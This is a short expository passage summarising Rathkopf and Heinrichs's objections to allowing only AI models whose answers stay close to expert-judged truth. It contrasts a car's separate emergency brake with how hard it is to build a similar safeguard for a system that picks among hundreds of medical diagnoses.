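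Rathkopf and Heinrichs also consider allowing only models whose answers never stray too far from the truth, as judged by experts. They object that nobody can test every possible input, and that the rule might exclude a strange but accurate model in favour of one that makes more mistakes. In a car, a separate brake that stops for any large object in the road can prevent some harm without limiting the model's answers. A comparable safeguard is harder to design for a system that chooses among hundreds of diagnoses, because a doctor may not be able to tell that an answer is wrong without repeating the diagnosis.
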